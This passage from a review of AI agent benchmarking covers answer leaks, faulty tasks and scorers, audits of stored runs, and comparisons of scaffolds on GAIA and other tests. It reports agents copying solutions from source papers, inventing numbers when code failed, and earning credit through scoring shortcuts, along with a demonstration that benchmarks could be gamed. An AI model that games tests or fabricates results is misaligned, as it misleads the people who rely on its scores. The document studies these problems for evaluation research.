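Testers can mark the affected questions wrong or run them again with the leaks blocked. Marking them wrong is quick but can lower an agent's score too much. Apodex-mini had leaks in 3.3% of its runs and still solved 76.2% of those questions once the leaks were blocked. Running them again lowered its overall score by 0.1 points, but marking them all wrong would have lowered it by about 2.7 points. Testers should use the same method for every agent they compare.

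A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web and makes runs cheaper and easier to repeat, but Chen and colleagues had to drop about a third of BrowseComp's questions to build BrowseComp-Plus. The remaining questions may be easier than average, because o3 could find the evidence for most of them when it knew the answer. An agent searching 100,000 documents also has far fewer false leads to follow than one searching the web. *CORE* (2026) addresses the size problem by testing agents on the same questions with a separate collection of about 553 million web documents.

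Fixed document collections don't prevent models from answering from prior knowledge. *DeepStress* (2026) assumes that current models cannot answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without the documents because the material is too recent. *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book scores of about 20% to 44%, which contradict this assumption.

Private answers, like those in GAIA's test set, keep the test itself out of training data. Angulo and colleagues argue that they close only one of five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model. Even if a model has never seen the questions, it may have:

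- read the documents on which the writers based them;
- learned the outcome of an event that it is supposed to predict;
- practised on many questions with the same pattern;
- found the answers during the test.

The claim is slightly too strong for the last route, because an agent cannot retrieve answers that nobody has put online. But reading the source documents is a real concern for GAIA, since many of its questions rely on Wikipedia and other public pages. Keeping the answer key private also prevents outside researchers from checking it for mistakes.

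Angulo and colleagues also point out that a benchmark's makers cannot certify that future runs will be free of leaks, so whoever reports a score has to say whether the agent could reach the answers and whether anyone checked. None of the 41 model reports and research papers in their audit covered all five routes, although the two people who classified the documents often disagreed.

Using fresh questions is the most direct way to keep a model from already knowing the answers, and it also leaves little time for the answers to spread online. But fresh questions take a lot of work. Every LiveBrowseComp question needed a writer, three people for each check and another person to compare their results. The questions also become less fresh as developers train new models on later data. They can be replaced, but then a change in an agent's score from one year to the next could come from the new questions.

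*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) cuts the cost of producing questions by using three AI agents instead of human annotators. Its 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, can be replaced regularly. Leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. That 11% ceiling is higher than LiveBrowseComp's 2%, so the cheaper method may produce more questions that models can answer from memory or by guessing.

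Testers who cannot write new questions can at least run each model with and without tools and publish both scores. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports both, and several strong systems kept some of their accuracy without search. Testers could also count only the questions that a model failed without tools, but then each model would be scored on a different set of questions.

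## Faults in tasks and scoring programs

A score can also mislead when nothing has leaked, because the benchmark itself may be faulty. Some tasks are impossible, and others let an agent pass without the ability they are meant to test. A scoring program can reject good work or accept bad work. These faults raise some scores and lower others.

### Two conditions for a sound test

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a test of agents:

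- **Task validity.** An agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to measure.
- **Outcome validity.** The agent passes if, and only if, it completed the task.

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 yes-or-no items. Of these, 10 cover tasks, 20 cover scoring and 13 cover what a benchmark's makers report. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and none met every reporting item.

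τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In one task, a customer asks the agent to cancel and refund an airline ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. τ-bench checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state, which here means unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Impossible requests like this make up 38% of the airline tasks, so a do-nothing agent scores 38%. That is higher than the 35% Zhu reports for OpenAI's o3-mini-high in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

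A fault in OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, lowered scores instead. OSWorld checks some web tasks by looking for a named element in a page's code. The element "search-date" disappeared from one site after the test's makers had written the check, so OSWorld marked correct actions as wrong. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one leading open agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. That figure is better read as the most an agent could lose, because 13 is 28% of 46, and the agent would have had to complete all 13 broken tasks correctly to lose that much.

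### What the seven failures include

According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, seven of the ten benchmarks "contain shortcuts or impossible tasks". The published score sheets support a weaker claim. Seven benchmarks miss at least one of the ten task items, and GAIA is one of them. It lost points for four omissions:

- its makers do not specify versions of tools such as Python;
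- they do not state how often an agent may call outside services;
- they supply no standard software for handling errors;
- they have no program that solves every task automatically.

These omissions make GAIA scores harder to reproduce, but none of them gives agents a shortcut or makes a question impossible to answer. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, missed only the item about software versions. τ-bench met all ten task items, because the researchers recorded the fault that rewards agents for doing nothing under scoring instead.

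GAIA met both scoring items that apply to it, since its questions specify an answer format and its answers are hard to guess. Some of its other marks look wrong. The researchers credited it with an unchanging environment, although agents taking the test search the live web. They also marked it down for having no protection against contamination, although its organisers withhold 300 answers and two other benchmarks got credit on that item for having a private test set. The checklist is useful to anyone building a test, but how many benchmarks fail it depends heavily on who fills it in.

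### How exact matching and judge models fail

Exact matching mostly fails by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which introduced a test of security investigations, gives examples in which an agent wrote "The final answer is" before a correct network address, or gave a full email address when the key had only the user name. Zhu and colleagues would not count such rejections as scoring errors if the task had specified the format, as GAIA's questions do.

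Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can when the scoring program strips out something that matters. GAIA's program deletes dollar and percent signs, so it would accept "17%" when the correct answer is $17. Exact matching also accepts any wrong answer that repeats a mistake in the answer key. Looser matching rules accept more wrong answers. For some tasks, WebArena only checks that the right answer appears somewhere in the response, so wrong or irrelevant statements around it do not lower the agent's score.

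A judge model handles different wordings better but can get the meaning wrong. On WebArena, a judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a route that takes 63 minutes. Judges also reject good answers, sometimes because of the instructions they are given. SimpleQA's original judge rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues found that the judge's grades also varied for a response that named the right governor of Assam and then corrected the dates in the question.

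SimpleQA's third grade, "not attempted", is another source of error. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, reports that the judge gave this grade too readily, applying it when a model invented a reason for not knowing, gave a name instead of a date, or produced garbled text. The Korean benchmark counts all of these as incorrect. Haas and colleagues, by contrast, added to the judge's prompt more examples of evasive responses, so that it would consistently grade them as not attempted. A model that falsely claims that no clear records exist could therefore get a different grade on each benchmark.

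This choice affects the F-score but not accuracy. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and declines the other 200. Its F-score is 1,000/1,800, or 0.556. If a stricter judge counts 50 of the refusals as wrong answers, the F-score falls to 1,000/1,850, or 0.541, while accuracy stays at 50%.

Like *BrowseMaster*, *DAGent* (2026) graded GAIA answers with a judge model instead of the official program. It used GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases, to keep its scoring consistent across benchmarks. This probably raises the score, since a judge accepts some wordings that the official program rejects. Running both scorers on the same stored answers would take little work and would show how much the choice of scorer affects the result.

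### Measured error rates

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the scorer had rejected its work. Another seven (4.7%) involved broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 22%.

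If an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of the runs marked as failures were actually successes, it completed about 46% of the tasks. This correction can only raise a score, because Dong and colleagues did not check any runs marked as successes and so could not count undeserved passes.

Answer keys have errors too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined 100 examples from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The researchers corrected 48 of them, including 41 where the query in the key was wrong. They also changed the data in six because a wrong query could produce the same result as a right one.

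The table compares these results with some of the checks on SimpleQA and Gaia2.

| Part checked | Benchmark | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and page checks | WebArena | 23 runs marked as failures | 5 were acceptable |
| Checks on the computer's final state | OSWorld | 57 runs marked as failures | 8 were acceptable and 2 had broken tasks |
| Checks on database records | WorkArena | 24 runs marked as failures | No wrong verdicts found |
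| Judge model | ExCyTIn-Bench | 163 graded answers | No errors |
| Judge model | SimpleQA | 300 graded responses | 2 disagreements with people |
| Judge model alone | Gaia2 | 450 agent runs | 72% agreement with people |
| Answer key | SimpleQA | 1,000 questions | About 3% faulty |
| Questions and answer key | SimpleQA, after filtering for difficulty | 1,218 questions | 145 removed |
| Questions and answer key | BIRD | 100 examples | 48 corrected |

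The samples are small. Five out of 23 is consistent with a true rate of 10% to 42%, and no errors in 163 answers with a rate of up to about 2%. Still, the judge models did very well on short answers and much worse on whole runs with many actions, which suggests that the type of response matters a great deal. GAIA's answers are short, so a good judge would probably make few mistakes on them.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for GAIA's answer key. Hugging Face users have opened threads disputing the answers to at least four of the 165 public questions, but these complaints are unconfirmed. If all four were justified, 2.4% of the public answers would be wrong. The same rate in the private set would mean about seven wrong answers. The top agent in June 2026 missed only about 20 private questions, so faults in the key could account for about a third of its errors.

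Haas and colleagues also found faults in SimpleQA that are not reflected in their count of removed questions. When they sorted 201 numerical answers to decide how much error to allow, they found that 16 were identifiers, codes or obvious mistakes rather than meaningful quantities. Some answer keys gave a full date when the question asked only for a month and year, and others were not specific enough.

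In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 20.6% of those for agents and tool use. Many of these flags may be false alarms. When the researchers tested the method with an earlier model on three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched a listed fault. The lists were incomplete, so some of the other findings were probably real too. If half of the flagged tasks were truly faulty, the overall rate would be about 13%.

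The same audit suggests that simple scoring makes questions harder to word clearly. In mathematics, where most answers are numbers that a program can check, unclear or incomplete instructions caused 65% of the major problems. In tests of information retrieval, which often need judge models or detailed marking schemes, 57% of the problems were in the scoring.

### When a fault makes a score misleading

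A benchmark can have a serious fault that has no effect on a particular score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a way to tell when it does. They use the term protocol validity for the requirement that an agent must need the intended ability to earn its score. The protocol includes everything between the task and the score, such as the files and tools an agent can reach, the feedback it gets and the scoring program. To count against a run, a fault normally has to pass three tests:

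1. **Exposed.** The protocol gave the agent access to information or control that let it avoid the intended work.
2. **Used.** The agent relied on that access.
3. **Credited.** The scorer gave marks for the result.

A score is still valid if the agent opens a file that it should not have been able to read but nothing in the file affects its answer, or if it copies from the file but gets no marks for doing so. However, a scorer that gives marks for an empty submission produces a misleading score even if the agent did not try to exploit anything. On τ-bench, for example, agents could pass some tasks by doing nothing.

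Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a fault with what they call the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. Measuring S_intended requires a fair comparison, such as a new run after someone fixes the fault. Without that comparison, an auditor can report that a run was misleading but not by how much.

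Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and testers find from its records that it used a shortcut in 12 of them. They close the shortcut and rerun those 12 tasks, and the agent passes five. Its score on the whole benchmark falls from 0.70 to 0.63, a gap of 0.07. On the 12 affected tasks alone, its score falls from 1.00 to 0.42, a gap of 0.58. The smaller gap equals the larger one multiplied by 12%, the share of tasks affected. A report therefore has to specify which tasks its gap covers.

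Chance can also inflate the gap. The testers chose these 12 tasks because the agent had passed them, and it might have failed some on a second attempt even with the shortcut open. If it passes such tasks 90% of the time, it would have passed about 11 of the 12 again, so closing the shortcut would account for about six of the seven lost passes. Testers can measure this effect by rerunning the tasks with the shortcut open and with it closed.

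### The audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 stored runs from 15 agent benchmarks, which did not include GAIA, SimpleQA or FACTS. A program picked out possible evidence of faults from each run, and a judge model, GPT-5.5, decided whether it showed a fault that had affected the score. The method then checked that the evidence the judge cited existed in the records.

The published counts add up to 431 runs with such a fault, or 18%. Of these, 331 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where 67% of the audited runs were affected. In most of those 331 runs, the agent had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution, although the task was meant to test whether it could work out the answer itself. AutoLab, a test of research and engineering, had a similar rate, with 24 of 36 runs affected. No other benchmark had a rate above 22%.

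The audit is good evidence that agents use shortcuts in ordinary test runs and get credit for them. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, its method was right in 29 of the 31 cases it reported and missed nine others. The audit is therefore more likely to undercount this kind of shortcut than to overcount it.

The audit does not show how common the problem is across agent benchmarks, for several reasons:

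- The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 runs that passed, out of 960. As a share of all runs, 331 is about 34%.
- For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious.
- Five sets of tasks had no affected runs, but four of those were internal test sets that outsiders cannot check. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that develops its own models.

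Shao and colleagues report five measured gaps, from 0.447 to 1.00, but each comes from a particular case or group of runs, so none measures how much a whole benchmark overstates an agent's ability. The gap of 1.00 comes from an empty submission that got full marks, and another comes from a test that the researchers constructed themselves.

The smallest gap, from Frontier Science, is also hard to interpret. The reported 0.447 is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the other runs (0.403). The two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, an agent persistent enough to find the paper might also do better without it, in which case the shortcut added less than 0.447.

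### Possible faults and published scores

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that the scoring set-ups of leading agent benchmarks, including GAIA, could give near-perfect scores to agents that solved no tasks, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

Developers can reply that a possible fault does not show that anyone used it to get a published score. Shao and colleagues' three tests support this reply, since the Berkeley result shows only that a fault was exposed, not that any agent on a leaderboard used it. The fault is a good reason to repair the benchmark, but not to dismiss every score on it.

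The reply does not show that the published scores are sound, either. To check them, someone has to read the record of each run, including every tool call and the answer the scorer received. GAIA's leaderboard does not require developers to submit their agent's reasoning, so for some entries outsiders may have only the final answers and the score.

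## Comparing agent architectures by their scores

An agent's architecture is the design of its scaffold: how many agents share the work, which of them plans, what tools they can call and whether anything checks the results. A leaderboard score depends on the architecture as well as the models, the number of attempts and the budget. Steel.dev's list of GAIA results has several agents at exactly 89.04%, including ShawnAgent v3.0, which uses GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and JoinAI V2, which uses GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models. These two may have equally good architectures, or one may have a weaker architecture but stronger models. Tuning to the test, leaked answers and scoring faults can also change the gap between two agents' scores.

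To find out what one part contributes, researchers have to change that part and hold the rest constant.

### One set of testing software for many agents

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which a team led from Princeton University published in 2025, makes such comparisons easier. A developer wraps an agent in a short Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software starts the agent on a separate virtual machine, records each model call and its cost, and passes the answer to the benchmark's scorer.

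The team made 21,730 runs, each an agent's attempt at one task. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web research, programming, science and customer service, for about $40,000. Few comparable results existed before. Earlier tests had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

Most of the scaffolds were task-specific, built for one benchmark or one kind of work. The team also wrote a general scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent. It makes a new plan every four steps, runs for at most 200 steps, and has tools for searching Google, reading web pages, running Python and shell commands, editing files and asking questions about images.

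On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of 45 published papers by running their code, the task-specific scaffold scored higher than the general one in 9 of 12 pairings with the same model. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks, it did better in 11 of 12. The advantage varied widely. GPT-4.1 solved 44% of the programming tasks in the task-specific scaffold and 2% in the general one, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% and 42%. On CORE-Bench, o3 reproduced just one more paper in the task-specific scaffold than in the general one. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so some of the task-specific scaffold's advantage may come from spending more.

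The team also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, more reasoning did not improve accuracy. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties. If reasoning effort made no difference, half of the 36 combinations, plus a few ties, would show no improvement. The result is therefore good evidence that more reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy, but weak evidence that it reduces accuracy.

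### What the logs contained

An agent may fail a task because the model reasoned badly or because its browser crashed. To tell these causes apart, HAL's team used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search agents' records for behaviour the researchers describe. They analysed 1,634 runs from three benchmarks. In about 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a software package it could not load.

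On AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web questions, the team found eight cases where an agent came across the official answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The agents did not always use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, found "McDonald's" listed as the answer to a question about late-night restaurants near a park, but still searched for the restaurant's opening hours. On CORE-Bench, some agents that could not run a paper's code guessed plausible results or wrote made-up numbers into the program.

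The logs also contained conflicting instructions about declining to answer. AssistantBench's instructions were to return nothing if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return some text and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained what was missing, and the scorer marked their explanations as wrong answers. Others, including Claude Opus 4.1, took the benchmark's warning against guessing so literally that they withheld answers they had found. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% on AssistantBench and o3 scored 38.8%, and part of that gap may be due to how each model handled these instructions.

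In another case, the team had to discard the official agent scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service test, entirely because some of the worked examples in its prompt were tasks from the test. The team had spent about $1,000 on runs before finding this in the logs.

Agents that used tools to check their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation doesn't show that checking caused the success, because an agent may get as far as checking its answer only when the task is already going well.

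### Two scaffolds on GAIA

HAL ran GAIA's 165 public questions in its general scaffold and in Open Deep Research, where a manager delegates browsing to a separate search agent. The team left the general scaffold's GAIA results out of its main analysis because it had not run every model in it, but listed them in the paper's appendix. Princeton has published newer results on its web pages *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*.

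The table includes every model with a result in both scaffolds. "High" and "low" are reasoning settings. A positive difference means the general scaffold did better. The margin is the 95% margin of error for two separate scores on 165 questions.

| Model | General scaffold | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost | Difference, points | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | $178 | 30.9% | $452 | +43.6 | 9.7 |
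| Claude Opus 4.1 (high) | 68.5% | $562 | 25.5% | $1,474 | +43.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high) | 70.9% | $180 | 30.9% | $535 | +40.0 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 | +28.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | $131 | 37.0% | $415 | +19.4 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | $8 | 19.4% | $19 | +13.3 | 9.4 |
| o4-mini (low) | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 | +10.3 | 10.7 |
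| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | $29 | 28.5% | $77 | +7.9 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | $73 | 24.9% | $143 | +5.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $74 | 50.3% | $110 | −0.6 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini (high) | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 | −1.2 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | $273 | 57.6% | $1,686 | −27.3 | 10.3 |

The general scaffold did better in 9 of the 12 pairings, the opposite of the pattern on the other two benchmarks. But the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 93 questions correctly in the general scaffold and 61 in Open Deep Research, where it also cost three times as much. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both, with 82 correct answers in the general scaffold and 83 in Open Deep Research. Claude Opus 4 did better in Open Deep Research. A researcher who tested only one of these models could therefore favor either scaffold or see no difference, depending on the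 model.

Statisticians call this an interaction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, its size is the difference between the two scaffold effects, 19.4 − (−0.6), or 20.0 points. The standard errors of the two effects are 5.4 and 5.5 points, so the standard error of the interaction is

√(5.4² + 5.5²) = 7.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. The interaction is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

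Seven of the twelve differences exceed their margins. The difference for o4-mini (low) falls just short, but it might exceed the smaller margin of a paired comparison. That margin would be 7.6 points if the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5.

HAL found a similar interaction on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, and most OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.3% in SeeAct and 38.3% in Browser-Use. GPT-4.1 was an exception, scoring 30.3% in SeeAct and 36.3% in Browser-Use.

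Stanford HAI's headline figure of 74.5% comes from the first row of the GAIA table on Princeton University's *HAL*, so it depends heavily on which scaffold HAL used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the general scaffold was still first on the site's home page in November 2026. But the team has stopped adding new models in order to work on reliability, so the table leaves out more than a year of progress.

### A good match or a bug

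A statistically significant difference shows that something other than chance separates two set-ups. The cause could be the architecture or a bug that affects one model in one scaffold. Suppose Open Deep Research were just as good as the general scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a technical fault ruined 34% of its runs with Claude. Claude's score would drop from 56.4% to 0.66 × 56.4%, or about 37%, which matches the table. If the fault did not affect GPT-4.1, the final scores would look like an interaction between model and architecture.

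HAL's team ran into several faults that could do this. OpenAI dropped a setting from o3 and o4-mini that many scaffolds relied on, so those scaffolds did not work with these models until someone fixed them. Model providers also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. If an agent exceeds the limit and does not try again, the scorer counts the missing answer as wrong.

Some of the GAIA results look suspicious. In Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 28.5%. In the general scaffold, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% without extended reasoning and 64.8% with it. Such large differences between close versions of one model probably reflect the set-up more than ability. The Claude Opus 4.1 run cost $1,307, so that agent did not crash at the start.

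On Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score falls when it moves to Open Deep Research, from 62.3% to 39.6% on Level 1, 55.8% to 39.5% on Level 2, and 46.2% to 23.1% on Level 3. A fault that affected tasks regardless of difficulty would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a scaffold whose prompts and output format suit the model badly. Someone would have to read the logs to tell which explanation is right. HAL's published log analysis did not cover GAIA, though the team has released the complete records in encrypted form.

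A later result on CORE-Bench narrows the earlier finding that a specialised scaffold usually beats a general one on that benchmark. Princeton's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 42.2% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 33.3% in the general one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, it scored 77.8% at about half the cost of the benchmark's own scaffold. The team corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the Claude Code score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. The earlier finding therefore applies only to the two scaffolds compared, both of which left the newer model far below the score it reached in Claude Code.

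### The accuracy-cost frontier

HAL plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other option is at least as accurate for less money. In HAL's paper, five GAIA runs are on it, all in the general scaffold:

| Model | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $8 | 32.7% |
| o4-mini (high) | $59 | 54.5% |
| o4-mini (low) | $73 | 58.2% |
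| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | $122 | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 (high) | $666 | 64.8% |

None of the 15 runs that Princeton lists under *HF Open Deep Research* is on the frontier. The highest-scoring run used GPT-5 and reached 62.8% at a cost of $360. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the general scaffold scored slightly higher for a third of the cost.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 74.5% for $178, making it cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 4, so Opus 4 is not on the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 64.2% for $122, is not on the frontier either, because HAL also counts mixtures of agents as options, since a user can send some questions to one agent and the rest to another. Sending a random 53% of the questions to o4-mini (low) and the other 47% to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also cost $122 but score about 65.9% on average.

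An agent can be on the frontier without being good. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of HAL's nine benchmarks, mainly because it was cheap, while the most expensive model was on it for only one.

Prices can move agents on and off the frontier even when their behaviour stays the same. An earlier version of HAL's GAIA table lists DeepSeek V3's run in the general scaffold at $4.97 and places it on the frontier. The paper lists the run with the same accuracy, 36.4%, but at $29.27, which takes it off. Presumably the agent processed the same text and only the assumed price differed. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when HAL's team counted tokens, and for one when they counted dollars.

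A fair comparison between architectures also has to account for cost. For the $666 that one run of Claude Opus 4 cost, a developer could run Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times and submit its most common answer to each question. If voting added even one percentage point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would take the lead. Similarly, a multi-agent system that makes five times as many model calls as a single agent should be compared with a single agent that can search five times as long or make five attempts. Otherwise, a gain from the extra spending may look like a gain from the division of labour.

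Both agents should also have the same number of attempts per question, and the best attempt should not be picked using the answer key. Testing several budgets helps, because one architecture might lead at $1 per question and another at $5.

### A company takes its own agent apart

HAL compares whole scaffolds, so it doesn't show which of their parts matter. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (July 2026) tries to divide the score of one agent, an AI business analyst called Leni, among its parts. The paper's lead author is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Leni, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

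On GAIA, a planner running on Claude Opus 4.6 breaks each question into steps. A small trained model sends each step to one of several Claude and OpenAI models, and another converts raw tool output into labelled fields, such as a value and its source. The planner compares these fields with the question and revises the plan if something is wrong, which it did on about 38% of the questions.

The paper gives accuracy as the developers add each part. SpreadsheetBench Verified is a set of 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks.

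| Configuration | GAIA, 165 questions | SpreadsheetBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 60% | 80.25% |
| With planning, or with a better prompt and scaffold | About 70% | 89.75% |
| With each step sent to a suitable model | About 74% | Not applicable |
| With checking | 75.2% | 91.25% |

By these figures, most of the improvement comes from the structure around the model, and only one or two points come from checking. The GAIA column is weak evidence for this because its first three figures are internal estimates, and the company did not record which attempts it counted for the middle two. The counting error behind the company's earlier figure of 77.6% was also twice as large as the roughly 1.2 points attributed to checking, so a similar error could easily hide or create that effect.

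The third row also changes the models used, so its gain does not come from the scaffold alone. The company has not compared Leni with simpler agents that use the same model and budget, or with several plain attempts at equal cost.

The contribution of each part depends on the order in which the developers add them. Checking came last, when few mistakes were left to catch. The spreadsheet results are detailed enough to show how this works. After the agent edits a spreadsheet, ordinary software recalculates every formula, and a small model compares the results with the task. The effect on the success rate is

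gain = (1 − p) × c × r − p × f × b

where p is the share of results that are right before checking, c is the share of errors that the checker catches, and r is the share of those that the agent then fixes. The second term is the damage: f is the share of correct results that the checker wrongly flags, and b is the share of those that the agent spoils while trying to fix them.

The checker reviewed 397 spreadsheets, 40 of which contained errors. It caught 8 of the 40 and flagged none of the 357 correct ones. The agent fixed 6 of the 8. The gain was therefore 0.101 × 0.20 × 0.75 (error rate × catch rate × fix rate), or 1.5 percentage points. With the same catch and fix rates, checking the base model's work directly would have gained about 3 points, because about 20% of its results were wrong. If the checker had wrongly flagged 2% of the correct spreadsheets and the agent had introduced errors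 into all of those, the 1.8-point loss would have outweighed the gain. Zero false alarms in 357 cases suggests that the true rate is below about 1%.

When the developers instead had the large model that edited each spreadsheet check its own work, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. They suggest that a checker works better when it did not produce the work. This is plausible, but the four-task difference comes from single runs. They also did not test an independent large model, so the small checker's advantage could come from its special training.

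### 803 stored runs and several possible scores

The re-grading that corrected Leni's GAIA score covered 803 stored runs from seven rounds of testing in March and April 2026. The company's version of the official scorer agreed with all 218 existing grades. The 25 runs that contained the address of a known GAIA-derived page covered 12 questions. In nearly all of these runs, the address appeared in search results and the agent did not open the page.

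Seven of the 165 runs behind the 75.2% were among the 25, and all seven had the right answer. The same records therefore support three different scores, depending on the rule:

- 70.9%, with one attempt per question and those seven successes counted as failures;
- 75.2%, with one attempt per question;
- 83.0%, with the best of several attempts, whose number varied by question.

The company's paper lists three rival agents at about 67%, 73% and 75% on the same questions, using figures their makers published. Leni appears to beat different rivals depending on which of its own scores is used. The paper does not claim that Leni is ahead, because none of the differences between Leni's 75.2% and the rivals' scores is statistically significant.

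### Consistency across repeated runs

Leni's developers ran all 53 Level 1 questions four times without major technical failures, and the agent got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right. The totals barely varied, but even between the two most similar runs, five answers switched between right and wrong. Someone comparing two architectures with one run each might take such changes as signs of different strengths.

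Technical failures can have a larger effect than the six tasks gained from checking. The agent solved 356 tasks in a run of SpreadsheetBench Verified when the company's servers had problems, and 365 in a full repeat two days later.

HAL's team has started measuring this kind of variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton's reliability dashboard covers GAIA and shows outcome consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84 for 15 agents. A score of 1 would mean that an agent's result on each question never changed from run to run.

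The most accurate agent on that page (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. An agent that fails the same questions every time is also consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It adds a lot of information when agents have more similar accuracy. For example, one agent has an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.60, while another has 68.5% and 0.84. A larger share of the first agent's failures are on questions it might solve on another attempt, and its score from a single run is less trustworthy.

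The dashboard also measures how well agents handle reworded questions. Scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, where 1.00 means rewording did not reduce accuracy. Since every scaffold adds its own wording to the model's input, some of the difference between two scaffolds could come from phrasing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 14 models. *New Paper*, its researchers' summary, reports that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability.

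Faulty answer keys distort some of these measures more than others. When the researchers cut τ-bench down to 26 tasks without known errors, predictability scores improved for nearly all the agents, but consistency did not reliably improve. Faulty keys lower predictability scores because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

### Stating uncertainty with few questions

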